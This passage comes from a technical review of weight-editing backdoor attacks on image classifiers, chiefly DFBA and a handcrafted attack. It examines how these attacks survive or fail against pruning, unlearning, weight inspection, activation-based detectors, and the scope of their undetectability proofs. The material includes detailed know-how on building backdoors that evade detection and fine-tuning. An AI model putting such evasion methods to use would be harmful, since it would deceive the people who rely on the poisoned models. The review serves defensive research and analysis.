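Pruning fully connected neurons is a harder test for the handcrafted attack because those are the neurons the guard bias silences. Cao and colleagues ran this test on MNIST with the architecture Hong and colleagues used. The handcrafted attack's success rate fell as they pruned more neurons.

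### Why pruning did not remove DFBA

Practically no clean images activate the standard DFBA path, so its neurons should be among the first that a defender prunes. Removing any one of them breaks the path, so pruning should defeat the attack, and Cao and colleagues accept that it can. The adapted version, in which clean images activate the path too, survived in their experiments.

For this version, Cao and colleagues replace the switch neuron's weights under the patch with random numbers with a standard deviation of 4,000, keep the neuron's original bias, and set the amplification factor γ to 1. They report a high success rate at every level of pruning and after pruning followed by fine-tuning. They explain that the trigger is optimised for these weights, so its signal is much larger than that of any clean image, and clean accuracy does not suffer.

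The backdoor can disrupt the classification of clean images even when the trigger's signal is much larger than theirs. Sixteen random weights of this size give the trigger a sum of about 25,500 on average. If the weights happen to balance out, the sums for random clean patches are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 4,600. That is less than a fifth of the trigger's signal, but with γ = 1 a positive sum still adds thousands to the logit for class 0. Ordinary logits differ by perhaps 10 or 20, so the network would classify a large share of clean images as zeros.

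The attack probably works on MNIST only because the lower right corner of the images is almost always black, and black pixels add nothing to the neuron's output, however large the weights are. If the weights outside the patch are zero, as in the standard attack, the neuron's output on a clean image with a black corner is just its old bias, or zero if that bias is negative. Photographs don't usually have black corners, and a convolutional filter also passes over the middle of the picture. For the CIFAR-10 test, Cao and colleagues report a 100% success rate but not the clean accuracy or the settings, and a network that gave the target class for every image would also score 100%.

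It is still unclear why pruning spares the neuron, since an output equal to a small bias should rank near the bottom. A few images with a bright pixel in the corner could raise the average, because a single output of 2,000 among 1,000 images adds 2 to it. But such images would also produce very large gradients during fine-tuning, which should damage the path, yet Cao and colleagues found a 100% success rate after 50 epochs of fine-tuning the adapted version. They don't report how strongly clean images activated the neuron, so the result has no satisfactory explanation.

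A test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has a similar gap. Cao and colleagues considered a defender who deletes every first-layer neuron that is always zero on clean images. To evade this, they used the variant that replaces the zero weights with small random numbers (with a standard deviation of 0.001). They report that the path's average first-layer activation was then higher than that of many other filters. But weights this small typically shift a filter's sum by only a few thousandths, which is far too little to activate a switch neuron that the bias keeps well below zero, so something else must have changed as well.

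The pruning experiments do establish that the attacker has to choose between a guarantee against fine-tuning and a better chance of surviving pruning. A path that is exactly silent on clean images is immune to gradients but easy to prune. Making it respond to clean images may help it escape pruning, but the guarantee is lost, and only experiments can show whether it resists fine-tuning.

### Unlearning a trigger that the defender has guessed

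I-BAU combines a trigger search with retraining. In its inner step, the defender looks for a change δ to the images that makes the network's errors as large as possible. In the outer step, the defender adjusts the weights θ so that the network labels the changed images correctly. Written as one problem, this is

min over θ of [ max over δ of loss(f(x + δ), y) ],

where f is the network with weights θ, x a clean image and y its correct label. If the inner step finds something like the real trigger, the outer step teaches the network to ignore it.

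The inner step has the same problem with DFBA as Neural Cleanse does, and should find only an ordinary weakness of the network. The changed images then don't activate the backdoor path either, so the outer step can't alter the path's weights.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after I-BAU | Success rate after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 95.51% | 95.58% | 100% |
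| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.01% | 93.05% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.15% | 18.59% | 10% |

The MNIST results fit this account. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU removed the backdoor but almost destroyed the classifier. Cao and colleagues saw the same result in every other setting they tried, and they conclude that the defence works only by sacrificing the model's usefulness.

The failure may be due as much to how I-BAU was run as to DFBA. Losing 62 points of accuracy is extreme for a method meant to repair models, and Cao and colleagues don't report what the same settings did to a clean network or an ordinary poisoned one. The 10% success rate is also odd, because with the default settings an untouched path would still give class 0 an advantage of 200, which should outweigh almost anything in the remaining network. Retraining must therefore have changed the path or made the other logits enormous. If it changed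 the path, images altered by a search can sometimes reach weights that clean images cannot, and a gentler version of the method might be worth trying.

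## Can the edited weights be found by inspecting the network?

A defender who has the model file can read every weight and see how each neuron responds to an image. Both attacks only change weights, so all the evidence is in the file. However, it is hard to distinguish a few hundred or a few thousand edited weights from the much larger number set by ordinary training.

### Comparing weight distributions

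The weights in a trained layer roughly follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so a defender can check whether a suspicious model's weights depart from it. Hong and colleagues plotted the weights of a handcrafted SVHN model, layer by layer, next to those of a clean model and a poisoned one. They chose the fully connected network because the attack changes a larger share of its parameters than in the other models. All three histograms closely follow the normal curve, and they conclude that a defender would struggle to identify the handcrafted model this way, even with a clean model for comparison. A defender who had the exact original, however, could subtract one set of weights from the other. They call this a statistical analysis but don't report a test statistic, only the plots. The caption also describes the plotted layers as the first and the third, although the network has only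 two.

A histogram can easily hide a small group of edited weights. The first layer of this network has 3,072 inputs and 256 neurons, which makes 786,432 weights. A 4 × 4 colour trigger covers 48 of the inputs. Suppose an attacker raises the weights from those inputs to eight neurons until they are close to the layer's maximum. The edit changes 384 weights, or 0.05% of the layer, and nobody would notice them in a plot whose middle bars contain tens of thousands. But if the layer's weights were normally distributed, only about 50 would lie more than four standard deviations from zero before the edit, compared with more than 400 after it.

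This example is invented, and the contrast in a real model would probably be smaller, because trained weights often have longer tails than a normal distribution and an attacker need not make every edited weight close to the maximum. Still, it shows a gap in the protection Hong and colleagues get by keeping every edited weight below the largest existing one. A defender who only looks for a new largest weight won't find the edits, but one who counts how many weights are close to the maximum might still notice something unusual.

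A histogram also ignores where the weights are. Shuffling all the weights in a layer would break the network but leave the histogram unchanged. A few hundred large weights are unremarkable if they are scattered across the layer, but very suspicious if they all connect to the same sixteen pixels.

In a convolutional network, the edited weights may even be visible to the naked eye. For the small SVHN network, Hong and colleagues overwrote one to three of the 32 first-layer filters with a copy of the trigger, in one colour channel each. A defender could plot all 96 grids of weights (32 filters in three colours) on one page. A copied checkerboard would look odd among trained filters because it strictly alternates between two values. A copied random patch would be harder to recognise. The meet-in-the-middle models have no such trace because their filters are unchanged.

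### The traces of a one-neuron path

The DFBA construction that Cao and colleagues describe leaves clearer traces than the handcrafted attack. The switch neuron ignores pixels outside the patch, and each later neuron on the path has a single strong input. The most distinctive trace is the path's connections to the logits, which have weight γ for the target class and −γ for all others. In an ImageNet model, one neuron would have 1,000 outgoing weights with the same absolute value, only one of them positive. Ordinary training would practically never produce this. A defender who found such a neuron could follow the strong inputs back, one neuron at a time, to the first layer.

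A search for exact zeros would miss the DFBA variant that uses small random numbers instead (with a standard deviation of 0.001), but each path filter would still depend almost entirely on one input. A defender could measure this by squaring a filter's weights and calculating the largest square's share of the total. For 400 normally distributed weights, the largest is typically about three standard deviations from zero, so its share is 9/400, or about 2%. For a path filter with one weight of 10 and 399 tiny ones, the share is over 99.99%. The share hardly depends on the amplification factor γ. With γ = 1.07 and 4,608 incoming weights, as in a wide layer of a deep network, it is still 99.6%, compared with about 0.3% for an ordinary filter.

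These tests are inferences from the construction, and their rate of false alarms on real models is unknown. Some harmless networks have similar features:

- Many developers prune networks to save memory, which leaves large numbers of exact zeros.
- Some efficient architectures use depthwise convolutions, in which every filter reads only one channel by design.
- Weight decay can shrink an unused filter until a single small weight dominates what is left. A defender would have to ignore filters whose weights are all tiny.

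Convolutional layers also weaken some of the traces. In a fully connected MNIST network, 768 of the switch neuron's 784 weights are zero, which is easy to notice. In the convolutional network, only nine of the 5 × 5 filter's 25 weights are zero. VGG16's filters are smaller than the patch, so the attacker has no reason to set any first-layer weights to zero, and this trace disappears. Batch normalisation and skip connections require further edits or a careful choice of channels, so the backdoor's path through a ResNet may look less tidy.

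The version that Cao and colleagues adapted to resist pruning is much easier to spot. Its first-layer weights have a standard deviation of 4,000, while ordinary weights are mostly well below 1, so a defender could find it immediately by looking for the largest number in the file.

### Reading the trigger from a filter

A trigger search fails against DFBA because the switch neuron gives it no gradient to follow. A defender who can read the filter's weights can instead calculate the trigger from them, as the attacker did.

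If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest sum that a first-layer neuron can reach before ReLU is

b + (sum of its positive weights).

For the switch neuron, this maximum is λ, which is 0.1 by default, and the pattern that reaches it is the trigger. The toy neuron with weights 2, −1 and 1.5 would have a maximum of 3.7 with an ordinary bias such as 0.2. A neuron that barely activates even at its maximum is of little use to a classifier, so a small positive maximum is a reason to inspect the neuron more closely.

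A defender could go further and turn every first-layer filter into a candidate trigger. The MNIST network has sixteen such filters, and larger networks often have 64. The defender would paste each candidate onto a few images and check whether they all receive the same label. A patch of this size should rarely have that effect on a clean network, but on a DFBA model the right candidate would make the network assign every image to the target class. If the network uses batch normalisation, the defender would first have to combine the normalisation's fixed numbers with the filter's weights and bias.

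The same check should work on the two handcrafted SVHN models with edited filters, since a matched filter also responds most strongly to the trigger. It would probably fail on the meet-in-the-middle models, whose triggers cause a large change across many existing filters instead of activating one. This is again an untested inference, but if it is correct, a short calculation with the first layer would reveal DFBA's backdoor.

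### How much a channel can amplify

Cao and colleagues did test one defence that works purely from the weights. Channel Lipschitz pruning relies on the fact that a backdoor must turn a small change in the image into a large change in the output, so some channel on the way has to amplify strongly. For a single neuron with weights w, the output obeys the bound

|ReLU(w · x + b) − ReLU(w · x′ + b)| ≤ |w| |x − x′|,

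where x and x′ are any two inputs and |w| is the length of the weight vector. If |w| is 10, the output can change by at most ten times as much as the input. For a convolutional filter, the defender arranges the weights as a matrix and uses its largest singular value, which plays a similar role. Where batch normalisation follows, its scale counts as part of the weights.

The defender calculates this bound for every channel in a layer and removes those above

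mean + u × standard deviation,

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the layer and u set in advance, for example to 3. The method needs no images and no retraining. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, describe it as pruning the neurons that are most sensitive to their input.

Cao and colleagues report that DFBA bypasses this defence, and DFBA's construction partly explains why. Setting weights in the first-layer filter to zero can only lower the filter's bound, which makes the switch less conspicuous. In later layers, a path filter with a single weight γ has a bound of exactly γ.

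How much γ stands out depends on the depth of the network. The next table uses u = 3 and the default γ, and assumes that the bounds of the ordinary channels in a layer average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. This mean and standard deviation are invented.

| Network | Channels in the layer | γ | Cut-off | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 32 | 10 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 16 layers | 128 | 1.59 | 1.62 | No, but only just |
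| 101 layers | 128 | 1.07 | 1.60 | No |

In the first case, the path filter's extreme value raises the cut-off by increasing both the mean and the standard deviation, but not enough for the filter to avoid pruning. The defender also needs to remove only one filter on the path to break the backdoor. So the reported result is easy to believe for very deep networks but surprising for a shallow network with the default settings, where the calculation suggests that pruning should have worked.

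*HAMLOCK* offers some indirect evidence about the first layer. It tested channel Lipschitz pruning on networks with a single edited first-layer neuron, chosen and shaped much like DFBA's switch. After pruning, the neuron still detected every triggered image in all seven combinations of dataset and network. On ImageNet, pruning also lowered VGG-16's clean accuracy from 69.3% to 54.1%. But these networks had no amplifying filters in later layers, which are the part of DFBA that pruning has the best chance of catching.

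The size of a filter's weights is more informative when a defender also measures how much the filter matters to the ordinary task. Li and colleagues deleted filters one at a time from ResNet-18 models with trained-in backdoors and measured how much each deletion increased the loss on clean and on triggered images. Filters that served the backdoor mostly had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to the ordinary task. They argue that weight decay keeps unimportant filters small, so a large filter that seems useless for the ordinary task must be doing something else.

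A standard DFBA path filter is an extreme example. Deleting it changes nothing on clean images that leave the path inactive, yet it has a weight of γ. Li and colleagues' repair method gives each filter a multiplier m between 0 and 1, and lowers the total

loss on clean images + λ′ × sum of (m × size of the filter),

where λ′ sets how much size counts. For a silent path filter, the loss doesn't depend on m, so the second term alone determines the outcome and pushes m to zero. The silence that protects the path from fine-tuning would therefore make it an easy target here, as it does for ordinary pruning. Li and colleagues' separate test for whether a model has a backdoor at all would probably be less effective. It measures the correlation between size and usefulness over all filters, and DFBA changes fewer than 20 of the nearly 4,000 main filters in a ResNet-18.

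### What shows in the last layer

However an attacker makes a backdoor, the last layer has to turn the trigger's signal into a win for the target class. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, therefore inspect only that layer. Let f(x) be the list of activations that the last layer receives for an ordinary image, and let d be the change that the trigger makes to it. For a target class t to beat every other class j, the network needs

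(wₜ − wⱼ) · f(x) + (wₜ − wⱼ) · d + (bₜ − bⱼ) > 0,

where w and b are the weights and bias for each class. The first term favours the correct class, so the other two have to outweigh it.

Yu and colleagues attribute the resulting traces to how training adjusts these weights. That explanation does not apply to an edit made by hand, but the inequality holds for any working backdoor. In the four-layer DFBA network, d is a single activation of 10, and the weights on it differ by 20 between class 0 and the other classes, so the second term is 200.

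An earlier detector looked only for a class with an unusually high average weight. Yu and colleagues examined several backdoored CIFAR-10 models and found this rule unreliable. In one ResNet-18, the target class had a raised bias instead, and in other models only the shape of the weight distribution was unusual. DFBA would also make the rule unreliable. The next table assumes that ordinary last-layer weights have a standard deviation of 0.03.

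| Network | Inputs to the last layer | Lead of class 0 in average weight | Lead in standard errors | γ in standard deviations of a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer MNIST network | 1,024 | 0.020 | 21 | 333 |
| ResNet-101 | 2,048 | 0.001 | 1.6 | 36 |

The average would reveal the target class in the small network but not in ResNet-101, where many of the 1,000 classes differ by 1.6 standard errors by chance. The largest weight would still stand out in both networks.

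Yu and colleagues built DFBScanner, which combines several such indicators and needs no images. On a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored models with 12 architectures, it detected 97.17%, and it wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models. It took about a millisecond per model without a graphics processor. The benchmark covers mainly poisoning, manipulated training and flipped bits in the stored weights. Yu and colleagues also list parameter modification, for which they cite a data-free attack. This attack appears to be DFBA, because the 73.3 milliseconds they give for it match the time Cao and colleagues report for ResNet-101.

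The overall rate does not show how well the scanner detects that attack, because the roughly 140 missed models in 5,000 could include every example of a rare kind. The handcrafted attack may be harder for such a scanner to detect than DFBA, because its last-layer weights stay within the existing range. In the SVHN networks, about 8 to 26 of the 256 weights for class 0 belong to the path. If each of these rose by three standard deviations, the average for class 0 would rise by 4.9 standard errors with 26 weights, which would be a clear sign, but by only 1.5 with 8, which would not.

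### Watching the path at work

A defender can also watch the network's internal activations while it processes an image. *HAMLOCK* applied two recent detectors of this kind to DFBA, along with some of the older tests.

The older tests, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, again flagged no DFBA model on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB or ImageNet, which supports the results of Cao and colleagues and extends them to two more datasets. STRIP and BBCAL, which examine incoming images without looking inside the network, did little better than guessing. STRIP blends each image with others and checks whether the label stays the same, as it should if a trigger determines it. On GTSRB with VGG-16, it flagged 12.02% of triggered images and 11.95% of clean ones, probably because blending changes the trigger's pixels by more than the switch neuron tolerates.

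The two detectors with access to the network's interior, IBD-PSC and TED, recognised most or all of the triggered images.

| Dataset and network | IBD-PSC: triggered images flagged | IBD-PSC: clean images flagged | TED: triggered images flagged | TED: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | not run | not run | 87.6% | 5.6% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 100% | 8.7% | 99.8% | 6.9% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 100% | 3.4% | 99.8% | 6.3% |
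| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 100% | 10.2% | 89.9% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100% | 8.0% | 81.2% | 8.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100% | 0.6% | not run | not run |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 100% | 0.6% | not run | not run |

IBD-PSC needs batch normalisation, which LeNet lacks, and TED was too slow for ImageNet.

*HAMLOCK* speculates that DFBA is detectable because its activation path runs through every layer and ends in a wrong label. The paper uses DFBA's detectability to argue for its own attack, which avoids a complete path, so there was an incentive to look for such a weakness. The test also used a plain square patch, so it doesn't show how DFBA would do if its attacker had prepared for these detectors. But detection rates near 100% on several networks are too high to be explained by how the paper presents them.

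The result is plausible given how the two detectors work. IBD-PSC multiplies the batch-normalisation parameters in some of the later layers and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. For most clean images, the label changes. In a DFBA model, scaling up the backdoor path's signal only raises the target class's score further above the others, so a triggered image keeps its label.

TED compares an image's activations with those of known clean images, layer by layer. In an ordinary network, an image classified as a 0 should increasingly resemble other zeros as it passes through the layers. Suppose a handwritten 7 with the trigger gives its path neuron an activation of 10, while the same neuron is at zero for all the clean images. This adds 10² = 100 to the squared distance between the 7 and every clean image, so the order of its neighbours doesn't change. The 7 stays among the sevens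 until the last layer, where the network classifies it as a 0. This argument assumes Euclidean distance and a path that leaks little of its signal into other neurons. These assumptions may not have fully held in one network, where TED missed nearly a fifth of the triggered images.

Both detectors are test-time defences that flag individual images, so their false alarms matter if triggers are rare. If one image in 10,000 carries a trigger, IBD-PSC would raise about 60 false alarms for each real one on ImageNet, and about 1,000 on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16. At that rate, a user could not investigate every alarm. However, an attacker who uses the trigger repeatedly leaves the same patch in multiple flagged images, and a defender comparing those images would have a good chance of finding it.

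## What do the data-free attack's proofs establish?

Cao and colleagues describe DFBA as "provably undetectable and unremovable" by various leading defences, under assumptions they call mild. Eggen and colleagues say it is undetectable only empirically, with no provable white-box guarantee. These descriptions are compatible because Cao and colleagues' four proven results concern how a backdoored network behaves on inputs that leave its backdoor path at zero. None of the results covers what someone could learn from the weights, which is what Eggen and colleagues are asking.

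### Theorem 1: the same outputs as the pruned classifier

Theorem 1 and the first two propositions compare the backdoored classifier g with the pruned classifier h, which lacks the neurons on the path. Theorem 1 states that g(x) = h(x) for every input x that does not activate the path.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Suppose that the ordinary neurons in one layer have the same activations, a, in both networks, and that the path neuron in that layer outputs s = 0. An ordinary neuron in the next layer then computes

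ReLU(w · a + us + b) in g, and ReLU(w · a + b) in h,

where u is its weight on the path neuron. The two are equal because us is zero. The next path neuron has no bias and no input other than s, so it also outputs zero, and the same argument applies to the following layer, up to the logits. In the first layer, the ordinary neurons receive the same pixels in both networks, and the switch neuron is off by assumption.

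The logits and probabilities are therefore identical, not just the labels. But the theorem does not compare g with the original network. Cao and colleagues expect pruning to reduce accuracy only slightly because it removes only one neuron per layer. This is a reasonable guess, but they do not prove it, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by up to 2.7 percentage points.

### What it takes for the path to be off

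Cao and colleagues use the condition from Lemma 1, that the weighted distance between the patch and the trigger is at least λ. This condition is too weak for a convolutional network because it covers only the pixels where the attacker normally puts the trigger, while the filter moves across the whole image. An image with the same pattern in another corner would meet the condition and still activate the path, as their own test of other trigger locations shows. The theorem becomes correct if the condition holds at every position of the filter (576 positions in the small MNIST network).

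The proof of Lemma 1 also assumes that every pixel value lies in the valid range, such as 0 to 1. In networks with batch normalisation or skip connections, later path neurons can be active even when the switch neuron is silent, so the condition has to hold for the whole path.

### Proposition 1: defences that use only outputs

Proposition 1 is that a defence that judges a model only by its outputs on a set of inputs reaches the same verdict on g and h if none of those inputs activates the path. This follows from Theorem 1, because g and h give the same outputs on those inputs. MNTD is this kind of defence because it fixes its query images before it examines the suspicious model.

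The argument also extends to a defender who chooses each query based on the previous answers. The first query is the same for both models, so the first answer is too, which makes the second query the same, and so on until a query activates the path. The proposition therefore covers every possible test of this kind.

The proof establishes only that such a defence flags the backdoored model exactly when it flags the pruned one. Cao and colleagues conclude that such defences cannot detect DFBA, because the pruned classifier is clean. But a defender could, for example, reject any copy of their ImageNet ResNet-50 whose accuracy on the 50,000 test images is below 75%. This test, which uses only the model's outputs, would accept the original (76.13%) and reject the backdoored copy (73.51%). It would also reject the pruned classifier, so Proposition 1 still holds. The defender would learn only that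 the copy differs from the original, not that it has a backdoor, but that may be reason enough not to use it.

### Proposition 2: defences that use input gradients

Proposition 2 makes the same claim for defences that use only the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Agreement at a single point would not be enough to prove this, because two functions can have the same value at a point and different slopes. But if the patch is further than λ from the trigger, every slightly different patch is also too far away. The two classifiers then agree in a small region around the input, so their gradients agree as well. (At a distance of exactly λ the gradient is undefined, and the result relies on the software's convention that ReLU has a slope of zero there.)

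Cao and colleagues apply this to Neural Cleanse, which also uses outputs, so the argument needs Theorem 1 too and has to cover the whole search. If the searches on g and h start from the same mask and pattern, and no image during the searches activates the path, every update is identical, so both searches end with the same patches and the same anomaly index.

The proof requires every image patch in a search to be too far from the trigger to activate the switch filter, which is a much stronger requirement than having clean starting images. A search with 1,000 steps, 32 images per step and ten target classes would create 320,000 altered images. In the small MNIST network, the filter would compare about 184 million patches from those images with the trigger.

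Cao and colleagues support the assumption by counting activations on ordinary test images, which the search has not altered. The assumption is probably true in most runs, since the search gets no gradient towards the trigger until it has almost found it. Recording the switch neuron's output during the search would have shown whether the assumption holds, but they don't report doing so.

### Proposition 3: fine-tuning

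According to Proposition 3, fine-tuning on images that do not activate the path leaves the path's parameters unchanged. An inactive ReLU neuron has a zero gradient, so the first step changes nothing on the path. The rest of the network does change, but this cannot activate the path, because the switch neuron depends only on the pixels and its own parameters, and each later path neuron depends only on the one before it. The path therefore stays inactive at the second step and every later one.

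The result holds for any learning rate and any number of steps. It also holds for optimisers such as momentum and Adam, which compute updates from current and past gradients, if they start with no gradient history. Weight decay is an exception because it changes even weights that have no gradient. As calculated earlier, it can disable the switch neuron if it shrinks the weights but not the bias.

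Updating the stored batch-normalisation statistics can also change the path's behaviour while Proposition 3 remains true. For example, the toy switch neuron's weighted sum is 3.5 for the trigger and 2.85 for a similar clean patch, and the attacker could implement its threshold of −3.4 as the normalisation shift.

| Stored mean | Stored standard deviation | Output for the trigger | Output for the clean patch |
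|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as delivered) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The weights are the same in all three rows, but in the second the backdoor no longer works. In the third, it responds to clean images, so later training steps can change it. Cao and colleagues' main fine-tuning experiment does not test this, because its MNIST networks have no batch normalisation.

The proposition also doesn't establish that the backdoor is unremovable, since a backdoor can fail even if its path is intact. The default logit advantage of 200 should outweigh anything that ordinary fine-tuning changes in the rest of the network, but this is a practical argument, not part of the proof.

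Many users also replace the last layer of a downloaded network to train it on their own classes. This deletes the large weights that connect the path to the target class. The new weights on the path neuron start at small random values and, without weight decay, stay there, because the neuron outputs zero on clean images. In a ResNet-101 with the default settings, the path neuron's output is at most about 93 and a typical initial weight is about 0.013, so the trigger would shift each new logit by roughly 1. That would rarely determine the predicted class, and the class it favoured would be random.

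### What a single exception can do

The propositions require that none of the defender's images activate the path. In the convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, one of the 10,000 clean test images did. At the same rate, about six of the 60,000 training images would too. This estimate rests on a single image, so the true rate could be far lower or several times higher. Still, a defender who fine-tuned that model on the full training set might well violate the assumption.

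One such image could be enough to destroy the backdoor. Suppose it belongs to another class and gives the switch neuron an output of 0.05. With the default settings, the later layers multiply this by 1,000, so the logit for class 0 rises by 50 and the others fall by 50. The network is now almost certain of the wrong answer. Raising the switch neuron's output by one unit would raise the wrong logit by 1,000 and lower the correct one by 1,000, so the gradient for its bias is about 2,000. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Cao and colleagues used, and with batches of 128 images, one step lowers the bias by

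0.01 × 2,000 / 128 ≈ 0.16.

The large amplification that makes the attack reliable also makes its guarantee against fine-tuning fragile. The trigger exceeds the neuron's threshold by only 0.1, so if a clean image activated the path during fine-tuning, the resulting update could stop the trigger from activating the neuron. Cao and colleagues did their main fine-tuning test on MNIST, where no clean test image activated the path, so this problem would not have shown up. If the defender crops, flips or recolours the images during fine-tuning, the guarantee holds only if the altered versions leave the path off too.

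### Defences outside the proofs

Cao and colleagues tested six defences, and the propositions directly concern only three of them.

| Defence | What it uses | Which results apply | DFBA version in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | Outputs on fixed queries | Proposition 1 | Standard |
| Neural Cleanse | Outputs and input gradients | Theorem 1 and Proposition 2, at every step | Standard |
| Fine-tuning | Weight gradients on clean images | Proposition 3 | Standard |
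| I-BAU | A search for harmful changes, then retraining | None, unless every altered image leaves the path off | Standard |
| Fine-pruning | Activations of internal neurons | None | Adapted |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | Weights | None | Adapted |

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of pruning can work against the standard attack, and changed the attack for each. Against Lipschitz pruning, they reduced the amplification in the middle layers and moved it to the output layer, which this defence does not prune. That explains how a shallow network could pass the test even though its default amplification factor would stand out.

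The theorems don't apply when clean images activate the path, as they do in the version adapted to fine-pruning. They also don't apply to the variant that replaces zero weights with small random numbers. Suppose 400 ordinary activations of about 1 reach the second path filter of the four-layer network through random weights with a standard deviation of 0.001. Their weighted sum is typically about 0.02, and two further multiplications by 10 can turn this into a change of 2 in the logits, so the backdoored and pruned classifiers are only approximately equal. Cao and colleagues say they didn't use this variant in the main experiments because it compromises their theoretical guarantees.

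The proofs do not cover defenders who read the weights, so they do not rule out detection by a scanner such as the one Yu and colleagues built for the last layer. A defender can also stimulate internal neurons directly. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes HTell, which skips the image, feeds random numbers into the network's final block, and checks whether one class receives unusually high confidence. HTell uses only outputs, but Proposition 1 does not apply to it because the random numbers give the last path neuron values that no clean image would produce.

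HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models in its main benchmark and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. That benchmark does not include DFBA, which was tested separately, but DFBA's construction suggests that HTell would detect it more easily in the four-layer MNIST network than in ResNet-101. Suppose HTell feeds random numbers between 0 and 1 into the last layer of the MNIST network, where the ordinary weights have a standard deviation of 0.03. The path neuron then gives class 0 an average lead of 10, and the average confidence in class 0 is close to 90%. In a clean network with similar weights, the leading class would get about 20%. In ResNet-101, the average lead is only about 1 and there are 1,000 classes, so class 0 would hardly stand out.

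A defender who doesn't know the trigger can also try to activate the path through the input. A downloaded model accepts any numbers as pixels, including values far outside the valid range, where Lemma 1 does not hold. For a switch neuron with sixteen weights of size 0.1, half of them positive, the bias is −0.7. If the defender inputs random noise with a standard deviation of 10, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 4, so the neuron activates at about 43% of positions. Almost every noise image would then activate the path somewhere, and after amplification class 0's score would lead by thousands. A clean network may also favour one class on such inputs, but probably by much less. Nobody appears to have tried this on DFBA. A service that checks pixel values before running the model would block it.

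### Why matching the pruned classifier is not enough

Theorem 1 places no limit on the weights that lead out of a silent neuron. An attacker could set them to a million without changing the outputs on clean images, because each weight is multiplied by zero. The proof therefore can't show that the weights look like those of a naturally trained network. A defender who inspects the weights may easily be able to tell two models apart, even if their outputs agree on every image the defender tries.

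The pruned classifier is also an artificial reference for the weights. It has one neuron fewer in each layer of the path, while the backdoored model has the standard shape, with edited neurons in those places. A proof of white-box undetectability would have to compare the complete sets of weights. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues attempt this for a different attack. Their clean reference, the original weights plus random noise, is also artificial, but their theorem concerns tests that read the weights.

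### What "provably" covers

Eggen and colleagues are right that DFBA has no cryptographic white-box guarantee, though they don't claim one for their own attack either and call its undetectability a conjecture. But "empirical undetectability" understates what Propositions 1 and 2 establish. The term describes an attack that has passed a finite list of tests, while the propositions cover whole classes of defence, including future ones, as long as the inputs don't activate the backdoor path.

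Cao and colleagues can therefore justify the word "provably" for a conditional claim about these classes and about gradient updates. They cannot prove that the condition holds for real images. They calculate how rarely the path activates by assuming random pixels, and otherwise rely on counts from test sets. Their claim that a particular defence will fail in practice thus depends on both a proof and these counts, and the counts are weakest as evidence when a defender alters the inputs.

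Cao and colleagues write that the formal guarantee requires the attacker to know the defence, and they recommend the pruning-resistant version when the attacker does not. In their tests, that version also evaded the other five defences, but none of the proofs apply to it.

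## What would provable undetectability require?

The proofs for DFBA cover only certain defences, and only while the backdoor path is inactive. Cryptographers call a backdoor undetectable only if no efficient test can detect it, even when the tester knows exactly how the attack works. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) formally defined this standard in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* and built backdoors that meet it, though in much simpler networks than those Hong, Cao and their colleagues attacked. Three preprints from 2026 try to extend such guarantees to deeper networks.

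### The advantage of a distinguisher

A distinguisher D receives a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Its advantage is

|Pr[D(backdoored) = 1] − Pr[D(clean) = 1]|,

where the probabilities cover the random choices of the attacker, the honest trainer and D itself. The first term is the detection rate and the second is the false alarm rate. A detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.85. A detector that flags every model catches all backdoors, but its advantage is zero.

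The advantage also determines how often a tester can correctly guess whether a model is clean or backdoored. If a fair coin toss decides which kind the tester receives, the best guess based on D's output is correct with probability ½ + advantage/2, so an advantage of 0.85 means 92.5% of guesses are correct.

Definitions of undetectability differ in what the tester may see. A black-box tester can only send inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box tester can also read every weight. White-box undetectability therefore implies black-box undetectability.

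Definitions of undetectability also differ in how much the tester may compute. Computational undetectability considers only efficient distinguishers, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and requires their advantage to shrink towards zero as the model grows. Statistical undetectability allows unlimited computing time and bounds the total variation distance between the two distributions of models, which is the largest advantage any procedure can achieve.

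Cryptographers usually want the advantage to be negligible, meaning that for models of size n it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further power. Some of the proofs below show only that the advantage is o(1), meaning that it tends to zero at an unspecified rate. That rate can be very slow, since an advantage of 1/ln n is still 0.07 when n is a million. With an advantage of that size, a tester who had a few hundred independent models from one supplier could combine the test results to judge fairly reliably whether the supplier plants backdoors.

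### What a finite test can show

Experiments can only put limits on the detectors they include. Suppose a detector flags none of 20 backdoored models. If its true detection rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14,

so the detector may still catch about 14% of such models, at 95% confidence. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 models, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even then, the result says nothing about other detectors. A proof of undetectability would cover them all, but it has to specify what the backdoored models are supposed to look like.

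### Neither weight-editing attack defines "clean"

Every version of the definition compares two distributions, so it needs a stated distribution of clean models. A single fixed clean network is not enough against a white-box tester, because a tester who has a copy of that network can detect any edit by comparing the two files, which gives an advantage of 1.

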